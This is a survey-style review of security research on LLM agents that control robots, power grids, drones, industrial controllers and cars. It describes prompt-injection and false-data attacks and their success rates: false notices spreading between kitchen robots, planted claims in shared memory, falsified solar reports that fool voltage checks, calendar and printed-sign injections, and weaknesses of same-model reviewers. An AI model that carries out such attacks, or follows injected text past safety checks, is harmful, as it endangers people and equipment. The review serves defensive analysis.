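| Team | Robot with the false notice | Other robots that acted for the attacker | Team finished its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Bob in 100% of runs | 3 of 5 |
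| Alice and Bob | Bob | Alice in 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Alice | Bob in 60%, Charlie in 60% | 2 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Charlie | Alice in 0%, Bob in 0% | 4 of 5 |

Without an attack, each team finished its task in 2 of 5 runs. The two-robot team finished at least as often when Alice received the notice, even while Bob broke things. In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with two or three robots, including ten in which both robots of a pair received the text, the team finished its task and the attacker's goal was also counted as achieved, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed all 13 attacks.

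The "goal achieved" category must include runs in which the robots broke only one of the two listed objects. When Alice alone had the notice, all five two-robot runs fell into this category, although the robots broke only 80% of the listed objects. This hardly affects the warning about supervision, since even one broken object is damage that nobody ordered.

The supervisor might also blame the wrong robot. When the notice was in Alice's observations, Alice averaged 23.6 useful and 0.6 harmful actions per run, while Bob, whose camera had recorded nothing unusual, averaged 2.0 harmful actions.

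### Why the spread ran one way

The shared prompt lists the robots' observations in a fixed order, Alice first, and the model's reply lists their actions in the same order. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to this order. They say a notice to Alice is already in the context when the model chooses Bob's action, whereas a notice to Bob arrives after the model has chosen Alice's.

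The second half of this account does not hold for a single model call, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its reply. Bob's notice is therefore available when the model chooses Alice's action. Order could still matter for a different reason, since models may give more weight to some positions in the prompt than to others.

Another possible explanation is that the model gives extra jobs to whichever robot is less busy. Bob took most of the harmful actions regardless of which robot had the notice: 2.0 to Alice's 0.6 when she had it, 6.6 to 0.0 when he had it, and 7.2 to 2.4 when both did. In three-robot runs without an attack, Alice averaged 19.8 useful actions and Bob 13.4. The researchers did not swap the robots' positions in the prompt, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. In either case, the notice can spread because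 a single model reply sets the whole team's actions.

A difference between five out of five and none out of five is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008 by Fisher's exact test). Three out of five against none is much weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.17). Nagaraja and colleagues also conclude that each teammate is less likely to be affected in a larger team, because Bob's rate fell from 100% with two robots to 60% with three. But Bob's rate was also 60% when they later repeated the two-robot test, so the data don't show an effect of team size.

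### Separate calls and the route through memory

The repeat was part of a test of a possible defence. Each robot got its own Actor call, with only its own observations and state, instead of one call for the team. The robots still shared the Planner, the Verifier, the task description, the subtask list and the memory. With the notice in Alice's observations, Bob acted for the attacker in 3 of 5 runs under the shared call and in none of the 5 under separate calls. Across both sets of shared-call runs, he did so in 8 of 10, and the difference from 0 of 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. In a three-robot version with separate calls, neither teammate did anything harmful.

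With separate calls, Alice's harmful actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run because the model could no longer assign them to Bob. The team still completed 50% of the attacker's actions, down from 90%. When both robots had the notice, Bob acted on it in every run.

Some of the attacker's text still reached Bob. In three of the five separate-call runs, the shared Planner put a harmful subtask in his list, and he ignored it. Nagaraja and colleagues then tried eleven more elaborate wordings in one run each. Seven took over the Planner and the other four aimed at the shared memory. None made Bob do anything harmful, though one made him stand idle. The researchers suggest that Bob didn't follow the attacker's instructions because they contradicted the task description.

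A twelfth wording avoided the contradiction by presenting the breakage as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. Alice's Actor wrote the false claim into the shared memory in all five runs. In four of them, Bob began to refer to the claim when explaining his actions, although the actions were correct. In one run, he broke the egg 13 steps after the team had finished its task.

The twelfth wording got past the separation but did less damage than the ordinary notice. The robots completed 10% of the attacker's listed actions, which amounts to one broken egg in five runs. The false claim also stayed in memory for a long time while Bob's behaviour looked normal, which is more worrying. A controller that keeps its memory between jobs could carry such a claim into a task where acting on it seems reasonable, but this experiment did not test that.

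Nagaraja and colleagues recommend separating the robots' inputs and shared state, protecting the task description from changes, and ending a run as soon as the task is complete. They did not test separate memories, which would also stop robots from telling one another where things are. They also recommend placing robots that handle untrusted input last in the prompt. This advice depends on their explanation of the order effect, and it would limit the attack's spread more than its harm. When the notice appeared only in Bob's observations, the attack did not spread to Alice, but the pair still completed 80% of the attacker's actions and never finished its task.

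These results all come from one kitchen and one small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, with five runs for most conditions. The contamination table lists two rates of 50% for sets of five runs, which is impossible. The direction of the main findings is credible, but the percentages could change a great deal with another model or a few more runs.

### An operator team in a nuclear control room

Many industrial teams have ranks and cross-checks, unlike LLaMAR's robots, which have equal roles. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room with five language-model operators. A senior operator has final authority, three others run parts of the plant, and a safety adviser reviews their decisions. The plant is a text-based simulator, far simpler than a real reactor. It tracks six critical safety functions, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them.

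The attacker can pose as an outsider, a manager or a supplier, or speak through a compromised auxiliary agent, and can send up to ten messages per session. Fixed rules determine how much authority each action needs, so an operator can't classify a dangerous step as routine. Important actions also need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against teams running on four models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a safety function. Every team in the replay received the same messages whatever it did, although the abstract describes the attacks as adaptive. In a separate experiment, the attacker wrote new messages in response to each team and succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The two experiments used different sets of attacks, so adaptation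 may not account for the whole gap, but the higher figures are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues infer that the models have almost separate weaknesses and that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could have blocked every attack in the set. They call this an upper bound. But chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern. If the four models failed independently at their measured rates, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model and practically none would defeat all four. Lee and colleagues also ran each model only once, so it is unknown whether a model would fail in the same sessions if the replay were repeated.

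All five operators in a team ran on the same model, including the adviser meant to catch the others' mistakes. In one configuration with all ten optional safeguards switched on, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many requests from attackers who claimed authority, while the GPT-based adviser vetoed such requests. These results cast doubt on using a reviewer that runs on the same model as the operators it reviews, though each figure comes from 72 sessions and Lee and colleagues advise confirming the size of the effect with more runs.

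### Grid agents and the data behind their checks

Developers of power-grid agents mostly don't rely on a second language model for review. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four systems that can act on a grid or a model of one: GAIA for dispatching power, PowerAgent for general workflows, Grid-Agent for correcting violations of operating limits, and GridMind for analysis. According to Rafy, only Grid-Agent's published design includes a safety check on each action before release, and that check is a sandbox run by a language model.

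Rafy's own system adds a deterministic safety check. It uses a model of the network to calculate the effect of each proposed action and blocks any that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid. In 500 trials under attack, it blocked all 421 unsafe proposals. The trials used no language model. The proposals came from a random generator set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, so that rate is an assumption of the test and doesn't measure how easily an attacker can deceive a grid agent.

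The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rafy used the same network model to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them. When the real line ratings were 20% lower than those used in the check, the check accepted 30.09% of the unsafe actions.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, turned this weakness into an attack. The setting is a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations, some of them held below full output. An agent receives requests to release more solar power, which raises the voltage. The usual check approves a request if, at every point j,

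v̂ⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max

where v̂ⱼ is the estimated present voltage, Δv̂ⱼ the predicted rise and V_max the legal limit. The agent and the check both take v̂ⱼ from the same estimate, which software computes from many measurements, including those that the solar installations report through their vendors' cloud services.

The attacker in this study controls the solar reports. Grid software normally looks for false data by testing whether any measurement disagrees with the overall estimate. But a local grid has few sensors, and at many points the solar report is almost the only information, so the estimate follows the false report and the two agree. The check approved 95% of the unsafe requests under attack, but would have rejected 99% of them without the attack.

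Xia's remedy replaces the estimated voltage with a reading yⱼ from a customer's electricity meter, which the attacker does not control:

yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ

Here τ is a small tolerance, set to zero in the main test. With four meter readings and a small trial release of power before full approval, the new check approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, up from 3%. Xia chose requests close to the limit, where small meter errors matter most, so false rejections should be less common on an ordinary working day.

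Xia's check caught more unsafe requests when it compared the four meter readings directly with the limit than when it fed them into the general estimate, where the false solar reports partly outweighed them. With both methods tuned to the same target for false rejections, the direct comparison let through 8% of unsafe requests and the estimate let through 32%.

An attacker who knew about the new check could get around an early version of it. The predicted rise Δv̂ⱼ depended on how much power the installations reported producing, and false reports made the rise look small enough that the check approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia then based the prediction on the operator's own commands, which reduced the figure to 20%. Errors in the grid's records also let unsafe requests through. When the records assigned a solar unit to the wrong phase of the supply, the meter labels, which came from the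 same records, repeated the error, and the new check still approved 12% of unsafe requests.

Xia expected language-model agents to accept the false estimate, as the usual check had, but they did better. Three Claude models could read the meters through a tool, with labels showing where each kind of data came from, and did so in 89–100% of episodes without being told to. Their decisions caused no voltage violation in 174 unsafe requests under the solar attack. But when the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. The new check, which the agents could not switch off, would have blocked all three approvals.

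The study shows that an agent can detect false data if it has a second source and consults it. Agent-Driver's planning agent had no second source when the function library supplied the false result. The study used one agent per request, so it doesn't show how a team of agents would behave.

### Drones and process plants

Drone researchers have mostly worked on getting language models to fly missions at all. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli (2026) tested six models on four simulated missions. The user describes the mission in plain language, and an agent controls the drones through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) uses the same protocol to connect any language model to drones that accept MAVLink, a widely used command language. A shared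 connection makes it easy to change the model, but it adds a component that every drone depends on.

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on simulated drones. The drones fly fixed routes over twenty ground sensors, and a language model decides which sensors they collect data from. The model relies on reports of each sensor's backlog, battery charge and signal quality. An attacker who alters these numbers can make the model choose unimportant sensors while urgent ones overflow. The altered numbers look plausible, so a format check does not detect the change.

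The defence compares each report with what the drones' positions and earlier visits would predict. Its detectors reduced the share of time slots in which the drones followed the attacker's exact schedule from 6.6% to 0.1%. But a defence with a high detection rate can still make the system work worse. This one increased data loss because, when a detector rejected a report, the system fell back on the last one it had accepted, which was soon out of date. The system lost 79% more data packets with one detector, and 74% more with the other, than it did with no defence. A simpler rule, which corrected any schedule that neglected a sensor, detected no attacks but reduced the extra packet loss caused by the attack by 37.5%.

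Researchers have built chains of agents to handle faults in chemical and other process plants. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a typical design. A monitoring agent watches the sensors, and an action agent proposes a change, such as a new valve setting. A simulation of the plant, called a digital twin, calculates the result, and a validation agent accepts or rejects the change. If the change is rejected, another agent asks for a new proposal. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) follows the same pattern and passes an accepted action to the plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a time limit. If the agents have not found a safe plan by then, the plant's safety system takes over.

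Testing an action in simulation protects well against a model's own mistakes but less well against false data. In *From Detection to Action*, the simulation starts from the plant's current readings and the fault that the agents have diagnosed. If an attacker has altered those readings, even an accurate simulation will predict the action's effects for the wrong plant conditions. Xia measured this weakness on the grid, but nobody seems to have measured it in these plant designs. *OperAItor* (2026), an open-source simulated chemical plant with faults, alarms and independent safety interlocks, could make such a test easier. Researchers can use it to compare ways of validating an agent's actions, though its scenarios so far cover only equipment and process faults.

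### From an accepted command to a lasting effect

A harmful command does not always cause physical harm, because an industrial process has controls that counteract it. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between harmful commands and physical harm by having language-model agents attack four commercial programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and heaters. The controllers were real, but the tanks and heating processes connected to them were simulated. Five models made a total of 240 attempts.

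| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Agent read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Controller accepted a changed value | 141 |
| The changed value was one that the process depends on | 137 |
| Process stayed in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Process stayed in the intended harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost every agent that could read from a controller could also change a relevant value. However, 62 of the 137 attempts that changed such a value did not produce the intended lasting effect. The controller kept running its own program, which could overwrite the change or work against it, and some goals required the agent to keep several linked quantities within a narrow range at once. The strongest model, GPT 5.5, succeeded in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it changed a relevant value, so this resistance depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

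Whether a relevant change has a lasting effect also depends on what the attacker can see. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more detailed information about the process on two of the controllers, the share of relevant changes that led to a lasting effect rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. An agent that legitimately runs a plant would normally have detailed information and permission to change settings from the start. If an attacker took control of such an agent, the gap between relevant changes and lasting effects might be narrower than it was for the outside agents in these tests.

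Nothing in the AI2-THOR kitchen counteracts a robot's command to break a mug, which helps explain why LLaMAR's attempted and completed actions were nearly equal. A car or a chemical plant has momentum, feedback and protective systems, so the share of harmful commands that a model issues may overstate the harm. But the protective systems in Zhou and colleagues' processes mostly reacted when a single quantity reached an extreme value. Agents could still hold the process in harmful states that stayed below those limits or combined several moderate values. The tests included no human operators, who might have stepped in, and no equipment that could break.

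## What is known from vehicles and plants in operation

Carmakers use language models in the cabin's voice assistant and in the driving software. The experimental controllers in earlier sections combine features of both, since they drive and also pass text between agents that share tools and memory. Production systems mostly do one or the other, according to what carmakers have published.

### Voice assistants in production cars

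Stappen and colleagues list three car assistants that run on large language models: BMW's uses Amazon's Alexa model, Volkswagen's IDA uses ChatGPT, and Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant uses Google's Gemini. In spring 2026, Google also began replacing its older assistant with Gemini in cars with built-in Google software. According to Lacsina's *Google replaces Assistant in cars with Gemini AI*, General Motors alone expected to bring Gemini to about four million vehicles from model year 2022 onwards. Existing cars receive this LLM agent through a software update.

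These assistants mainly operate comfort functions. A driver can adjust the temperature or defroster by telling Gemini how she feels, according to Kumari in *Cars with Google built-in get Gemini for natural interactions, car control*. Gemini also answers questions using the owner's manual, reports the battery charge and summarises incoming messages.

The messages matter for security because other people write them. Kumari reported that Google planned to add Gmail and Calendar. Leong (2026) reported in *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* that in October 2026 Google extended a feature called Personal Intelligence to cars. The feature draws on the user's connected Google apps, according to GadgetBond's *Gemini rolls out globally to Android Auto* (2026). The same assistant can therefore read text from strangers and, in some cars, operate equipment.

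The Chinese carmaker Li Auto gives language more influence over the car's movement. IT之家's *理想汽车 OTA 9.2.0 开启推送* lists the changes in a software update of November 2026. One new agent plans routes and can include places stored in the car's memory. Another adjusts lights, air conditioning, sound and fragrance together, and the assistant can use stored information about the user in conversation. A separate function passes spoken commands to the driving system. It accepts several instructions in one sentence and asks for clarification when the meaning is unclear. A person outside the car can also tell the car which space to park in.

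Li Auto's system is the closest to the experimental designs of the production systems described here, because it has several agents and a memory, and it passes spoken commands to the driving system. But the agents for maps and cabin settings don't drive the car. How far a false memory could spread would depend on whether the agents share one memory and on what checks a spoken command must pass before the car moves.

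### Language models in the driving decision

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published one of the more detailed descriptions of a commercial system, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Two components process data about the car's surroundings in parallel. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this model can signal that the car should take another route. A third component, the decoder, combines both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The cars run smaller models that Waymo trained to imitate the large ones.

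Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the vision-language model's contributions "hints". The company considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. In its design, the fast component doesn't have to wait for the vision-language model to finish reasoning, which avoids part of the delay that SafeCoop's simulator concealed by pausing.

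The components mainly exchange learned numerical codes and structured data about objects and roads. Neither post describes a function library, so Long and Li's attack has no obvious entry point. However, a diagram in Waymo's 2026 slides shows text prompts among the model's inputs and written rationales among its outputs. A text input is a security problem only if outsiders can influence it, and the diagram does not show whether they can.

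Waymo adds a validation layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls the layer independent, but it is based on AI, unlike the fixed check that Eslami and Yu proposed, and the decoder that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relied on those signals to perceive the road, one perception error could affect both the paths and their validation, as in Agent-Driver. Waymo doesn't explain in its posts whether the layer has its own perception.

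Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to evaluate its driving model so that the model does not evaluate itself. But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they could inherit the same flaw. Waymo also uses expert judgement and data from the road, which reduces this risk.

Two Chinese carmakers describe their driving systems as a single vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images into driving actions. Interfax's *Li Auto представила технологию автономного вождения с функциями водителя-человека* reports that Li Auto's MindVLA combines spatial, linguistic and behavioural intelligence in one model. Li Auto (2026) announced that it had sent a strengthened VLA model to customers' cars that January.

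According to XPENG (2026), its second-generation VLA turns images directly into driving commands, without the usual "language translation". XPENG's *AI Transforms the World* (2026) reports that the company began delivering it to customers in March 2026. Il Messaggero's *XPeng, la futura P7 a guida autonoma* notes that traffic law still limits it to driver assistance in customers' cars, so the driver remains responsible.

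XPENG's newest plan looks more like a chain of agents. *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026) describes three layers. The first interprets goals and plans tasks, the second chooses actions, and the third handles real-time control. Agent-Driver divides the work similarly, but XPENG's layers may not be separate language models exchanging text. XPENG's cars and humanoid robots also share data infrastructure and technology for control and safety, so a flaw in a shared part could affect both.

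XPENG uses agents to train its driving model. From software version 6.4.0, they run a training loop without human direction, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026). The company claims that this makes training 10 to 12 times faster but has not published the test conditions. An attacker who misled these agents might alter the model before it reached any car. The experiments in earlier sections did not test this kind of attack.

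Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all use a foundation model trained end to end, meaning that developers adjust all its parts together. None of the makers discussed here describes a group of LLM agents that discuss or divide the driving decision in text, so the attack rates from Agent-Driver cannot serve as estimates for cars on sale. Combining functions in one model removes the messages an attacker could forge but makes more of the car depend on that model.

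### Industrial control

Industrial suppliers also sell language-model products. Siemens, for example, offers an assistant that helps engineers write programs for industrial controllers. It differs from an agent that runs a plant because an engineer can review the program before loading it. In the process-plant designs in the previous section, agents do that review.

Those designs are experimental and provide little evidence of how many working plants have adopted such agents. The public record may underestimate industrial use, because plant operators have little reason to announce what software runs in their control rooms, whereas carmakers advertise new software to their customers.

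### A crash caused by a voice command

The clearest case of physical harm from a car's voice control involved no attacker. On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a highway in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20 to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead and soon hit a barrier (Ismail, *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, 2026). The driver tried and failed to turn them back on by voice, according to CarNewsChina's *Car crashes after voice command kills headlights* (2026).

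Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that a Lynk & Co sales executive confirmed the incident and apologised the next day. The company sent out an update so that drivers can switch off the headlights only by hand. The published accounts do not establish that a language model interpreted the command, so the crash is evidence about voice control in general.

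Other cars had the same weakness. Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) reports that "turn off all lights" worked on moving Zeekr cars and on the Deepal S05. Tesla asked the driver to park first, and Xiaomi required the car to be in Park. Ismail adds that cars mostly blocked explicit commands to turn off the headlights, but vaguer commands worked on some models. A filter on wording fails when a different phrase leads to the same action. Xiaomi's rule avoids this problem because it restricts the action, however the driver phrases the command.

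Language models may not solve the problem of ambiguous requests. Stappen and colleagues cite CAR-bench, a test of car assistants in which even leading reasoning models consistently resolved unclear requests less than half the time. Newer models may do better. The crash also shows that a cabin assistant can endanger people without access to the steering or brakes. An attacker who could plant a command in such an assistant might be able to cause harm by controlling only the lights.

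### What researchers have demonstrated on real products

A demonstration on a real product proves that a weakness exists in something people own, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm. Such demonstrations are common for connected cars, and most do not involve language models.

Researchers at PCA Cyber Security took over functions of a Volkswagen ID.4 through flaws in its Bluetooth software, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. An administrator account without a password and two further flaws gave them deeper access. They operated the heating, wipers and sunroof, tracked the car, recorded a conversation and read messages on a connected phone. They did not report controlling the steering or brakes. An attacker must be within Bluetooth range, and the car or driver must accept the connection.

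Switching off the wipers in heavy rain could be as dangerous as switching off the headlights at night, so Volkswagen's claim that customers were never at risk needs qualification. The company took 18 months to begin sending out the fix.

DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reports another flaw, which affects models from brands including Honda, Toyota and Jeep. Online services can expose whole fleets at once. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes how hackers could unlock cars and start their engines by using fixed credentials in the software and bypassing the login checks. Both automakers have since fixed these flaws. More than a third of software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from external apps, websites and cloud services, according to research that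 McRae (2026) reports in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

The most relevant demonstration on a language-model product took place in homes, where text from a stranger had a physical effect through an assistant already in public use. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, researchers hid commands in a Google Calendar invitation to make Gemini operate smart-home devices, according to Gizmodo's *Get Ready, the AI Hacks Are Coming*. The study describes 14 attack scenarios that use emails, calendar invitations and shared documents (Schneier, 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*).

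A car assistant that reads the same calendar could face the same attack. But the car version may have different permissions and filters, and Google may have changed Gemini since the demonstration. It would take a test on a production car to find out whether a planted invitation can do more than change the temperature.

Attackers could also use printed signs, though researchers have tested this only on experimental systems. In an attack called CHAI, signs with misleading text changed the decisions of DriveLM, a driving model, in 81.8% of tests, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. In one example, the model chose to turn left although pedestrians were crossing. The tests used simulations and a miniature robotic car. Black text on neon green failed to deceive the model, but yellow text on a darker green succeeded, according to The Drive's *Research Shows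 How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*.

Production systems can't ignore all instructions in the scene, because they have to follow some of them. Waymo, for example, uses its vision-language model partly to understand a police officer's hand signals. Telling a genuine direction from a forged one is harder than blocking all text. CHAI does not show that Waymo's cars would follow a forged direction, since they also use lidar, radar, maps and the validation layer.

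### Compromised tools and connectors

Long and Li assumed that an attacker could write to the function library. There is evidence from ordinary software that attackers can get malicious tools to users. The OWASP top-ten list by Sotiropoulos and colleagues includes a malicious package on npm, a public repository of JavaScript software. The package imitated a connector for the email service Postmark and secretly copied users' emails to the attacker. This real compromise exposed emails but did not control a machine.

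An attacker can also exploit a connector that is not itself malicious, and needs write access only to something the connector reads, not to the connector. Stappen and colleagues describe CurXecute, a vulnerability in the programming tool Cursor, in which an attacker posts hidden instructions in a public channel of the messaging service Slack. As in EchoLeak, the instructions take effect only when a user's ordinary question leads the agent to fetch them.

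These cases show that an attacker can reach an agent through a false connector, which corresponds to the poisoned library in Long and Li's experiment, or through a Slack message, which resembles false text in a robot's observations. Neither case shows how often such an attack would succeed against a carmaker.

### Why the lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a multi-agent LLM controller in safety-critical use, and no such attack on a production car seems to have become public by late November 2026. The lack of reported attacks offers little reassurance because, as far as makers' descriptions show, these controllers have not yet had years of use in thousands of vehicles.

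Even a year without an attack on 100 cars with such controllers would provide little reassurance. If attacks struck at random, this record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of 3% per car, since a fleet with that risk would have about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Attackers also choose their targets, and they may ignore a small experimental fleet until the same software runs in a million cars.

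Companies also disclose little. Ismail notes that reports of such incidents rarely include both proof of what happened and an acknowledgement from the maker. The headlight crash had both because a dashcam video circulated online and an executive responded publicly. A car that brakes for no visible reason after reading a false message would leave less obvious evidence, and its owner might blame a faulty sensor.

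To rule out an attack, an investigator would need the exact prompt, the retrieved memories, each tool's output and the version of every component at that moment. A record of speed, steering and braking shows what the car did but not where the false information came from. It could even lead the investigator to blame the wrong component, as in the kitchen tests with Alice and Bob. If several companies' agents are involved, each company may hold only part of the record, as Ko and colleagues warned. Some attacks could therefore already be in accident files as ordinary malfunctions, although there is no evidence that any are.

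## Hazard and dependency analysis of shared components

Agents that run on the same model can fail together, and the two threat analyses described earlier cannot represent this. Safety engineers have methods for finding shared causes of failure, but they developed them mainly for accidents. Some of these methods work less well than others when someone causes the failure on purpose.

### From a loss to an unsafe command

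System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe control actions, meaning commands that are dangerous in a particular situation, and their causes. Unlike many older methods, which start from a component failure, STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. It therefore suits Long and Li's attack on Agent-Driver, where each agent drew a reasonable conclusion from a false tool result.

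The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, which contains the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), each controller has a process model, which represents what it controls, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to generate commands.

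In an LLM agent, the process model is largely the text in the prompt, and the language model acts as the control algorithm. The function library, memory and messages are feedback channels that supply this text. Two agents that share a prompt therefore work from the same description of the road, and two agents that share a language model tend to react to a given description in the same way.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists these as a missing command, a harmful command, wrong timing or order, and wrong duration. In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adds that engineers may respond to these causes by changing or adding a controller, after which they repeat the analysis.

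The STPA outline in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association (VDA), goes directly from unsafe commands to safety requirements. That shortcut would be a mistake for a controller with shared resources, because an engineer could correctly require the planner to slow for obstacles without ever examining the library the planner uses to detect them.

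### One case worked through

Nobody seems to have published an STPA of Agent-Driver, but the design is public in enough detail to work through one case. The loss is death or injury. The hazard is that the car gets closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. The controller is the planning agent, and its command is to slow down.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner continues at speed although an obstacle is ahead |
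| Harmful when given | The planner brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Wrong timing | The planner slows only when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Wrong duration | The planner stops braking while the obstacle is still in the lane |

Starting from the first row, the analyst asks why at each stage:

1. The planner continues at speed because its prompt describes the lane as clear.
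2. The prompt describes the lane as clear because the perception agent passed on a tool result with no obstacle in it.
3. The result had no obstacle in it because the perception agent called a function that an attacker had added to the library.
4. The perception agent called that function because it chooses by description, and this description contained a ready-made call.
5. The description reached the agent because the software loaded the library without checking where its entries came from.

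The analyst also has to explain why no later stage corrected the error. The reasoning agent reads the same tool result. The memory search compares the car's own motion with past scenes, so it may well retrieve a scene in which driving on was right.

The collision check can replace a dangerous path if the attacker has altered only the object detector, because the occupancy grid still contains the obstacle. If the attacker has altered the occupancy function or the check itself, the dangerous path passes the check.

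In these scenarios, the planner issues an unsafe command. STPA also covers correct commands that the vehicle does not carry out properly. For example, the planner might correctly choose a slower path, but an altered collision check could replace it with a faster one. An analyst who examined only the planner's decisions would miss this.

The causes lead to constraints that engineers can test. One of them needs a stopping distance,

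d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m.

| Constraint | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The controller must not drive with a function whose code or description differs from the approved version | Change one character in each description and one line in each function, one at a time. The controller must refuse to start every time | A malicious function that was already in the approved version |
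| The planner must not treat an empty detection as a clear lane unless a source outside the library agrees | Replay scenes with an obstacle ahead while the detector returns nothing. No plan may hold its speed | A second source that the same attacker controls |
| At 50 km/h, the car must stop before any stationary obstacle that is at least 23 m ahead when it comes into view, whatever the library functions return | In closed-loop simulation, make every function, including the collision check, report a clear lane | Braking for an obstacle that does not exist |

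The second and third constraints apply equally to a detector that misses a pedestrian by accident. The third also limits which component can do the braking. If the car had to wait two seconds for a language model, it would need 44 m instead of 23.

Preventing unnecessary hard braking, the second row of the first table, requires a constraint that conflicts with these. A designer might require two sources to agree before the car brakes hard. If one source reports an obstacle and the other a clear lane, the car cannot satisfy both rules. STPA reveals the conflict before the system is built, but engineers have to decide whether braking unnecessarily or failing to brake is worse.

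VDA rates the effort of STPA as medium to high, so having language models draft the analysis is appealing. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this and then applied STPA to the tool itself. Its software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. One hazard they found was a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

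When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles for sound analysis, and a weaker pair recovered 12. An analysis can therefore be incomplete even when its set of slots is complete. If the same model drafts the hazard analysis and drives the car, it may miss the same hazards in both tasks.

### Turning constraints into rules on tools and data

A constraint in a document has no effect until software enforces it. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to derive rules that a program outside the agent can check before each tool call.

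The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the medical appointment is the reason. This disclosure happens even though no attacker is involved and each tool works correctly.

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, so they count both a leak and a delay as losses. From these losses they derive two requirements and restate each as a rule precise enough for software to check. The first rule restricts the flow of data by prohibiting any email from containing details private to people other than its recipient. The second fixes the order of tool calls by requiring an email to every attendee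 after each change to an event.

The program enforces such rules in four ways. The calendar examples in the table come from the paper, and the driving examples show how the same scheme might apply to a controller like Agent-Driver.

| Type of rule | Calendar agent | Possible use in a driving controller |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | Private data going into an email | Results from an unapproved tool going into the planner's prompt |
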